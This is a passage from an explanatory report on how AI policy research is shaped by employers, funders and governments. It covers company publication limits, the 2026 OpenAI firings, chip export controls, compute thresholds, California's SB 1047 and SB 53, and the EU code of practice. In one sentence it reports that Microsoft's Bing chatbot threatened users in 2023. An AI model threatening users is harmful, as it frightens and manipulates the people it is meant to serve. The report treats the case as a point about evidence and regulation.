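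OpenAI offered to support Brundage's next project with money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and promised not to review his work before publication. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the support might reduce his independence or appear to. He went on to found the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Auditors need access to the companies they check, so he still has to balance access against independence, a trade-off he left OpenAI to escape.

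### How far to discount a speaker

A senator who dismisses a company's warning as hype may be reasoning well, even if the speaker is honest. Suppose she thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and then hears someone make it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives her new belief:

> belief = 0.2 × T ÷ (0.2 × T + 0.8 × F)

T is the chance that this speaker would make the claim if it were true, and F is the chance they would make it if it were false. The figures below are invented.

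| Speaker and claim | T | F | Her new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor: AI will soon be far more capable | 0.8 | 0.1 | 67% |
| Company researcher: the same claim | 0.8 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Company researcher: our own safety controls are failing | 0.3 | 0.02 | 79% |

She believes the company researcher less than the professor because exciting claims help to sell the company's products and shares, so its staff might make them even if they were false. Even if inside information made the researcher certain to speak up whenever the claim was true, raising T to 1, her belief would rise only from 33% to 38%.

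An insider who says something that hurts their employer is more convincing than a professor, because few people would do that without good reason. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues who stayed then endorsed his concerns. Insiders usually have to risk their jobs to use this credibility.

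Warnings that AI is dangerous are hard to place in the table. David Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win rules that suited it. A senator who agrees with Sacks will put Anthropic's warnings in the second row, and one who thinks the warnings frighten away customers will put them in the third.

### Disputes over research inside companies

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru in December 2020 is the best-known case. Gebru co-led Google's team on AI ethics and had helped show that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. With Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others, she wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned about the energy used in training, racist and sexist text in the training data, misdirected research effort, and machines fluent enough to fool people. Google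 was already using such a model in its search engine.

Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper, and soon afterwards she announced that the company had forced her out. Fortune (2020) reported that Jeff Dean, head of Google's AI research, told staff she had offered to resign and Google had accepted. He said the paper "didn't meet our bar" because it ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also complained that Google had only a day to review it.

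MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives reasons to doubt this account. The draft had 128 references and mentioned several efforts to shrink models and measure their bias. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures, never for the quality of the literature review. Dean's complaint about the deadline is more plausible, although the conference would also review the paper. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and the conference published the paper in March 2021.

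The same paper also shows how tenure protects researchers. Bender was a tenured professor, so she gave the magazine the draft and discussed it openly, but she asked it not to name her Google co-authors for fear of repercussions.

Google had tightened its rules earlier that year. According to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), it told researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying topics such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, it asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A longer version of the report, Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), also lists bias in Google's services as a sensitive topic. A senior manager told researchers to "take great care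 to strike a positive tone" in a study on content recommendation, but added that they needn't hide the real challenges. Google declined to comment.

By 2025 companies also had commercial secrets to protect. Seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that vetting had become stricter, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company could hold back strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that it also held back work showing Google's models doing worse than rivals and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If that is right, DeepMind was avoiding trouble of any kind as well as protecting its image.

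Publishing restrictions may also lead staff to leave a company. Zeki, a firm that tracks scientists' careers, found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in a recent 12-month period went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta (Fortune, 2026). Zeki's researchers think the publishing rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. But rivals were offering the most sought-after researchers hundreds of millions of dollars at the time, so the rules may have had little to do with the departures. DeepMind didn't respond to questions about the findings.

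### OpenAI's economists and the 2026 firings

The economics team that Brundage handed over in 2024 had its own dispute a year later. Tom Cunningham left the team in September 2025, writing in a farewell message that it was caught between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED investigation. At least one colleague had also left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that OpenAI had allegedly grown "more guarded" about negative results, such as findings on how many jobs AI might replace.

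OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said that it had expanded the economics team's work and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects but was "not just a research institution", and that people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes of its technology. Kwon's remark is compatible with Cunningham's complaint, since a company that feels responsible for outcomes has a reason to publish research on a problem only when it can also offer a solution. Friedlander's reply doesn't rule out suppression, because a team can expand its work and still hold back its worst findings.

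Most of WIRED's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did publish some of the team's work, including research on how people use ChatGPT that Cunningham co-wrote. He now works on measuring AI's abilities at the testing nonprofit METR, according to his staff page, *Tom Cunningham*. An Anthropic economist who reports large job losses is agreeing with the company's chief executive, who often warns that AI will automate a great deal of office work. Those warnings make Anthropic look more open than OpenAI, but a better test would be whether Anthropic would publish a finding that its chief executive was wrong.

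The sharpest recent dispute is over researchers talking to outsiders. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, identifies them as the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had been urging companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says that OpenAI allowed him to discuss a version of this proposal without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that its investigators later named Greenblatt as a suspected leaker.

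OpenAI said the three had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns. Its investigators found that some of them used disappearing messages on Signal, an app OpenAI hadn't approved for the purpose. The three deny sharing any secrets and say they never got a written explanation. Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to it. Greenblatt also denies leaking.

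Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have fired three less outspoken employees for the same conduct, but the effect on others may be the same either way. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, though he is not a neutral witness.

### Who can speak out and keep the job

The firings came as company researchers were speaking more freely than ever. Curi describes a small group of elite scientists who criticise their employers online and sometimes get their way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers criticised it. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California.

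Companies put up with this because such scientists are scarce and rivals want them. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that public objections work partly because companies fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys. An OpenAI spokesperson instead attributed the company's positions to what it sees in its own technology. Executives also had to respond to growing political hostility to AI, so they might have changed course without pressure from staff.

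A policy researcher has less bargaining power and can't count on the same tolerance. Brundage was a senior manager and still found the limits too tight.

Researchers who leave an AI company aren't always free to speak about it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, and OpenAI abandoned the practice once the agreements became public. California's 2025 AI law protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it doesn't give them a right to publish papers.

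Outside researchers who want access to AI companies face limits too. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, citing trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but told its own employees not to share some information with them, such as the design of its models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood examine its safety systems, and METR said the company redacted some of the findings it could share. A nonprofit evaluator that accepts such terms gets much closer to the technology than a professor can, but gives up some of the independence that makes it credible.

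### Limits on government staff

Government researchers have some legal protection that company staff lack. The First Amendment restrains the US government but not private employers, so an official who writes an article about AI as a private citizen may be able to challenge a dismissal. Courts weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the agency's need to function. But in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) the Supreme Court held that the amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, so it doesn't protect an analyst who calls for stricter chip controls in a work memo. Whistleblower law protects a narrower range of speech, such as reports of illegal conduct or a specific danger to public safety.

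Other rules limit what officials can publish or campaign for. The Hatch Act bars federal employees from political activity on duty and from using their office to influence an election. Ethics rules generally stop them taking outside pay for articles about their official work. People who had access to classified information may have to submit manuscripts for review even after they leave government, which could affect anyone who worked on AI and national security. British civil servants have to carry out ministers' decisions even if they disagree, and usually need permission to speak publicly about their work.

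Government rules on financial conflicts of interest are stricter than in the other settings. It is a crime for a US executive branch employee to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless an exemption or a waiver applies. A researcher who joins from an AI company and still owns its shares may have to sell them or stay out of decisions about the company. But waivers weaken the rule. The White House granted waivers to Sacks, who kept some of his investments while he worked on AI policy.

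Removing a financial interest doesn't make an official independent. Listeners will assume that an official's public statements follow the administration's line, and the administration can withhold findings it dislikes. After the US testing centre stopped issuing safety reports, its staff couldn't publish their own.

### How independent are academics?

Tenure protected Bender's right to speak, but many professors still depend on companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study in which the large majority of computer science faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. These ties range from a small student award to a second job.

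Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, measured funding ties more precisely. They used a publication database to find the funders acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, then sorted those funders into companies and public or nonprofit bodies. Companies funded 0.6% of papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The table covers 2018 to 2022.

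| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Share of papers | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 10% | 86 |
| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 51% | 44 |
| None | 19,820 | 40% | 10 |

Company-funded papers are widely read, but the funding itself isn't necessarily the reason. Companies recruit well-known professors and produce tools that later researchers have to cite, such as Meta's PyTorch software.

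Some of the study's other results are weaker than they look. Gnewuch and Ruas say that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other funding. They appear to have calculated these figures by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers (570 by 4,801 and 893 by 25,190). An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. Because the index grows more slowly than the number of papers, this method favours the smaller group. They also say that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but they report a correlation of 0.133, which implies less than 2%. Company-funded papers cite one another more than average, but papers in the other two groups do so even more.

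The main result for someone choosing a university job is that public and nonprofit money supports five times as many papers as company money does. The true company share must be higher, because researchers sometimes forget to name a funder and may not disclose free computing power or consulting fees. The sample also consists of technical papers, while many AI policy scholars work in law and political science, where they need much less computing power and so have less reason to ask companies for help.

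Academics can also be partial without company money. Tran and colleagues borrow a distinction between "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the choice to a policy they favour, and "honest brokers", who use it to widen the range of options. Tenure protects professors in either role.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024, 17 researchers proposed basing AI policy on better evidence. According to Stanford RegLab, they warned that major legislation might do more harm than good if lawmakers didn't understand the risks it addressed. They wanted more research on those risks, more transparency from developers, monitoring of harm after release, better defences and less division among AI researchers.

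The timing made the proposal contentious. California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Newsom vetoed it that month and said policy had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Transformer noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy also opposed the bill and doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks.

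Casper and colleagues replied that waiting for evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from collecting it, because companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Casper and colleagues also noted that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had long demanded more proof to delay regulation. They argued that uncertainty can justify postponing limits on what developers may build, but is a reason to adopt rules on testing, record-keeping and reporting quickly. Of 15 such measures, they judged that the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government AI institute, while the EU had adopted nine.

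They also found that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded firms including World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) listed only university and research institute affiliations. In October 2024 the group added a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and that the views were personal. Casper and colleagues objected that the note still didn't name the companies.

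Casper and colleagues were right about disclosure, because a legislator can't decide how far to discount a speaker without knowing who pays them. It's harder to show that financial ties changed the proposal's text. Twelve other people signed it, and its demand for transparency would burden companies like Meta. Casper and colleagues also warned against treating everyone who calls for evidence as part of one camp.

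In July 2025 the group, now 20 authors, published a revised version in *Science* that makes a stronger case for acting early. It acknowledges that tobacco and oil companies misused demands for evidence, and argues that policy should speed up the production of evidence instead of waiting for it. It recommends incentives to test models before release, compulsory disclosure of safety practices, and legal protection for outsiders who probe models in good faith. Casper and colleagues had asked for much the same, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about how much proof governments need before they restrict a model.

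### Foundations and government grants

Gebru and Brundage both started nonprofits after leaving their companies. Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 with grants from foundations including MacArthur and Ford. Google can no longer ask her to withdraw a paper, but she needs donors to fund her work.

A foundation usually influences research before it begins, by choosing which proposals to fund. It may leave grantees free to publish any conclusion, but its choices determine which questions get several years of work. This influence is harder to see than Google's sensitive-topics review, because no manager has to tell anyone to change a sentence. A grantee who wants another grant may also avoid criticising the foundation or its favourite ideas, as some staff avoid criticising their employer.

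Donors' reputations can also affect how readers judge the researchers they fund. Brundage expected some readers to dismiss him because he knew many effective altruists, although he had often criticised the movement. This matters to anyone at an institute with a grant from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor also invested in Anthropic. A hostile senator can easily cite that connection against a paper, even though it doesn't make the paper wrong.

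Government money can be just as political. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent researchers working with its AI Safety Institute a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". The National Science Foundation then cancelled many grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, including some for misinformation research. Because public and nonprofit funders support half of the conference papers, a change of government may threaten more academic work than any company could.

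Having several small funders is safer for researchers than having one large one, because they can keep working after losing any one of them, but few young researchers have that choice.

### Whom people trust about AI

Surveys mostly measure whom people trust to build or govern AI, which isn't quite the same as whom they believe about it. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various bodies to develop AI. Respondents had the most confidence in university researchers and the US military, with about half expressing at least a fair amount, and the least in Facebook.

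Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland found a similar ranking in a larger survey of 17 countries, published in 2023. More than three quarters of respondents had confidence in universities and research institutions to develop and govern AI in the public interest, while about a third had little or no confidence in governments and companies to do so. KPMG, which sells advice on AI, collaborated on the survey, so a reader might also give these results slightly less weight.

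In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Around six in ten adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, and about as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. Experts were nearly as doubtful about the companies, but their answers varied by employer. Among university experts, 60% lacked confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. People may choose employers they already trust, or they may come to trust their employers after joining.

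These surveys asked about institutions in general, but an experiment in medicine tested particular messages. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health or no funder. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high with company funding as with government funding. The doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials as heavily as less rigorous ones.

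Politicians may not react to AI warnings as doctors do to drug trials. If they do, a company researcher can't regain much trust by using better methods, because listeners are reacting to the funder. Publishing data that a university or a rival can check would probably do more, but that is also what the company's publication review is most likely to stop.

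## Tracing AI policies back to the people behind them

An official can meet and trust a researcher and still do what the ministry had already planned, so meeting logs and surveys of trust can't show whether the researcher influenced the decision. To find out, political scientists use process tracing: they take one decision and reconstruct, from dated documents and testimony, how an idea reached it and who passed the idea on at each step. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines the method as the systematic examination of "diagnostic evidence", meaning evidence that helps to separate one explanation from another.

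Dates alone are weak evidence that a paper influenced a policy. Suppose a think tank proposes a testing rule in March and a ministry issues one in June. The ministry may have read the paper, but it may also have had its own draft in January, or the same accident may have prompted both. James Mahoney, in an article listed by BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, treats showing that two events happened and showing that the first caused the second as separate tasks. Citations are not much better evidence, since agencies often cite comments they reject and officials use ideas without citing anyone.

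Collier sorts evidence into four tests, which differ in whether failing rules out an explanation and whether passing is enough to confirm it. The table uses Bayes' rule again, with invented numbers for each test, starting from a 30% probability that a certain paper influenced a certain rule.

| Test | Example of the evidence | Chance of finding it if the paper mattered | Chance if it didn't | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
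|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The official once met the author | 0.6 | 0.4 | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | The paper came out before officials settled the text | 0.95 | 0.4 | 50% | 3% |
| Smoking gun | The rule repeats an odd mistake from the paper | 0.2 | 0.01 | 90% | 26% |
| Doubly decisive | Complete internal records show why officials changed the plan | 0.95 | 0.01 | 98% | 2% |

A paper that came out too late almost certainly didn't influence the rule, but plenty of papers come out in time and have no influence. Not finding a smoking gun is only weak evidence against influence, because most advice leaves no trace. According to BetterEvaluation, evaluators rarely have doubly decisive evidence. Collier warns against treating these categories of evidence rigidly, and a note he added in 2019 credits Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations can be true together.

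Each of the five cases below describes the first proposal, then the people who took it to officials, wrote the text and changed it, and finally what is still guesswork.

### The chip export controls of October 2022

Saif Khan, a lawyer with a master's degree in physics, was a research fellow at CSET when he began writing about the chip industry. CSET's *Saif M. Khan* page lists a December 2019 memo on the "chokepoints" that the United States and its allies could use to limit China's access to chipmaking technology. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) set out a fuller plan, in which the allies would, as a rule, refuse to license exports of their most advanced chipmaking tools to China, so that it would have to keep importing its best chips. He also wanted them to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial uses, and he advised against acting alone where another country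 could supply the same goods.

Like Khan, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended export controls in its 2021 report. Chris McGuire led the commission's research. The first Trump administration had already produced the legal tool for such controls. In 2020 it used the "foreign direct product rule" against Huawei, which let it restrict goods made abroad with American technology.

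Some of the thinking came from an AI company. Ben Buchanan, then at CSET, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that Washington should worry less about data and more about computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said the strongest technical signal had been a 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which measured how AI improves with more computing power. Dario Amodei and others wrote it at OpenAI before they founded Anthropic. Buchanan disclosed that he now does some advising work for Anthropic, so he has a reason to favor the paper, though many other people also rate it highly.

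The authors then took the idea into government. By 2021 Buchanan, Khan, McGuire, Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, another CSET researcher, had joined the Biden administration, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Chhabra ran technology policy at the National Security Council. Carnegie Endowment (2026) researchers, who also interviewed former officials, found that his team settled its approach in a strategy paper by summer 2021 and had a first plan for the controls late that year.

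The rule then took most of another year. Treasury officials argued that the United States would have more leverage if China stayed dependent on American technology. On the sale of chips, Khan's 2021 paper was arguably closer to the Treasury's position than to the final rule. Nvidia lobbied hard, in what one official called a "scorched-earth campaign". Biden sided with the National Security Council, but the Carnegie researchers concluded that the lobbying and the disputes between agencies had slowed the decision and made the rollout more cautious. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises. One official said this "enabled us to pull the trigger". *The United States Announces Export Controls* records that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule on 7 October.

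The final rule was stricter than Khan's plan in two ways. It stopped sales of the best AI chips to China almost entirely, and the United States acted before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to join, which they did in January 2023.

Different accounts credit different people with designing the policy. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect. Semafor described Buchanan the same way, according to the Washington Examiner, and *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) did so for Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. All three may have been key architects, but crediting each of them with the whole policy would overstate their combined influence.

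There is good evidence that CSET's people shaped the controls. They had published the main ideas before they took office, and they held the posts that drove the rule. It's less clear that their papers persuaded anyone. The Wire China reports that they were told to work on controls for chipmaking tools as early as Biden's transition. Someone senior evidently wanted such controls already, and may have hired them for that reason. Most of the people interviewed were also proud of the policy, and both sets of interviewers probably spoke to some of the same officials.

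Buchanan doesn't give the papers most of the credit. He said the theory hadn't been that difficult and that the hard part was getting the government to act. In one meeting, a colleague told him that he had worked out the theory but that "what we're doing here is practice". Some limit on chipmaking tools would probably have come without CSET, since the Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch to stop selling China the most advanced ones. The ban on AI chips, which came less than two months before ChatGPT, is the part that most plausibly depended on this group.

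The group's influence weakened after it left. The Commerce Department tightened the rule in 2023, and Buchanan regrets not using that year's better technical measure from the start. In August 2025 the second Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some restricted chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. By then many of the government's export control specialists had left.

### Training-compute thresholds

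Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold places extra duties on developers who use more than a set number. The number of operations is a crude guide to danger, but a developer can work it out before training starts, when there is no model to test.

President Biden's order of October 2023 used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. The idea of tying rules to computing power had been around for several years. In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a possible threshold in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They came from GovAI, universities, companies and think tanks, and included Brundage and Jade Leung, both then at OpenAI.

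Two people from RAND took similar proposals to the Senate. Matheny, who had left the White House to run RAND, testified in April. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he suggested using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report large training runs. Jeff Alstott, who had also worked in the White House, made a more demanding proposal in September in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023), the other two witnesses that day came from CSET and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, so senators heard only from think tanks.

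| Source | Date | Threshold for models | Threshold for computing clusters | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | 19 April 2023 | 10^27 bit operations | 1,000 AI chips | Report to the government |
| Alstott | 19 September 2023 | 10^26 operations | 10,000 advanced AI chips | Reporting, security rules and independent assessment; officials could hold back unsafe models |
| Biden's order | 30 October 2023 | 10^26 operations | 10^20 operations per second | Report to the government |
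| EU AI Act | Agreed December 2023 | 10^25 operations | None | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports |

Matheny's figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it is in bit operations. If an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, his threshold is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations.

White House staff wrote the order with help from RAND. In a hostile but useful letter to Matheny in September 2024, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Cruz cited a Politico report that Alstott and others at RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the threshold. Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND was helping. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

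Cruz then claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. It covered many of the same subjects, but its requirements were weaker, and no official could stop a model's release. According to a summary by the law firm Brownstein, companies had to report their training runs, security measures and safety test results, and the Commerce Department could redefine which models and clusters the rules covered. The threshold for clusters was also higher. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so a cluster needed roughly 50,000 of them to reach the order's limit, five times Alstott's figure.

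The matching 10^26 is weaker evidence than it looks, because several people had reached the same round number. If the order had copied Matheny's unusual "bit operations", that would have been nearly conclusive. The reported drafts are much better evidence than the matching number, though the public can't compare them with the order line by line. Cruz also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million for work on AI risks in 2023, and Matheny was one of the trustees who oversaw Anthropic when Biden signed the order. Neither fact shows that RAND's advice was wrong, but both explain why outsiders wanted to see it.

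The EU's figure of 10^25 is harder to trace, and the public record doesn't show who chose it. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no threshold for general-purpose models, and negotiators agreed on one about six weeks after Biden's order. They may have borrowed the American idea and lowered the number, but they could also have worked from the same papers the Americans read. Alstott described 10^26 as several times more than anyone had yet used, so the American rule initially covered no existing model. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, above the European threshold.

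*Training Compute Thresholds* (May 2024) explains both rules and finds the EU's approach mostly in line with its own recommendations, including the chance for a developer to show that a model above the threshold isn't dangerous. The paper came out after negotiators had settled the Act's text, so it fails the hoop test, though a reader who overlooked the date might think it had inspired the Act. The researchers could have shared their views privately in 2023, but that would need separate evidence.

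President Trump revoked Biden's order before the Commerce Department had finished the rule for regular reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. But Trump's scheme is voluntary, and his order rules out "a mandatory governmental licensing, pre-clearance, or permitting requirement", as *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* reports.

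The EU's threshold is still in force. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), it probably counts computing used to fine-tune a model before release as well as the main training run, whereas Biden's order left this unclear. Neither counts computing that a model uses while answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a capability that once took 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold, if the model uses more computing for each answer.

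### California's second attempt

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. In California a bill's sponsors often help draft it and campaign for it, so nonprofits had a direct part in the text. The bill used the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order and added a second condition, that training had cost more than $100 million.

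Companies changed the bill before it passed. In July 2024 Anthropic sent lawmakers a list of objections. The August amendments removed a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

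On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would take advice from a group of experts including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. She and Rishi Bommasani, one of the group's main writers, had also signed the call for evidence-based AI policy that month. So Newsom picked academics who had already been publicly cautious about the bill, although the group's final report, in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. The group recommended more transparency from developers, whistleblower protections, reporting of serious incidents and outside evaluation.

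Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, early in 2025, mainly to protect whistleblowers. In July, three weeks after the report, he added transparency rules and said he was following the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 as the legislature passed it | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue |
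| Safety plan | Write one, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | Publish one and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Most of the new duties in SB 53 started as company practice, since the leading developers already published the safety frameworks that the bill made compulsory. That probably made the bill easier for them to accept, and Anthropic endorsed it. Amendments also removed the outside audits that the July version would have required from 2030.

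SB 53 provides unusually good evidence that a report mattered. The act's findings mention the group's recommendations, Wiener, who wrote the bill, publicly credited the report, and the new clauses were added within weeks of its publication. But Wiener needed Newsom's signature, so he would have had good reason to cite the governor's own experts even if he had already decided on a transparency bill. The report may have served mainly to let Newsom sign a law on a subject on which he had vetoed a bill a year earlier. That would still be influence, but it would depend heavily on the governor having asked for the advice.

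The people who campaigned for SB 1047 also deserve some of the credit. Their bill failed, but without it there would have been no veto and probably no expert group. SB 53 now faces pressure from Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, which also assigned tasks to the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

### The EU code of practice

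Outside researchers wrote much of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the idea came from the AI Act. The Act gives developers general duties, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks", and tells the AI Office to encourage codes that fill in the details. The Office began the work in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants and chose 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code.

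Several of the chairs have already appeared in these cases. Bengio led the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair of the group on governance. Its chair was Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford. Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright while he was working on the Californian report. Their earlier writing had made them known to officials, and the AI Office then chose them to do the drafting.

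They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission released the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. Because the drafts are public, anyone can see what changed. An early draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they could consider, leaving cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control as the compulsory ones. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested the change.

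Industry had been pressing for a lighter code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft requirements "unworkable" in February 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the big developers got special workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups in the larger meetings mostly had to submit short questions and vote on each other's questions with emojis. The US government also objected to the code.

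The pressure came before the change, which is consistent with industry influence. But the chairs also had a legal reason to narrow the list. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and illegal discrimination is not specific to them, since an ordinary hiring program can also discriminate. Zaks allows that both explanations could be true. The chairs' notes and a record of what companies said in the workshops would help show how much each one mattered.

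The chairs also kept some demands that companies disliked. Developers of models with systemic risk have to give external evaluators free access for testing (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The final code also requires these developers to write a safety framework, a practice that began at a few companies and became part of both European and Californian regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

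Outsiders can't tell which sentences came from which chair, or how much AI Office lawyers rewrote before publication.

### Outside audits and AVERI

Brundage was arguing for outside audits long before he left OpenAI. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), he and dozens of co-authors from companies, universities and institutes recommended a task force on how third parties could audit AI systems and who would pay. Other academics had already been auditing commercial AI systems, such as facial recognition, for several years.

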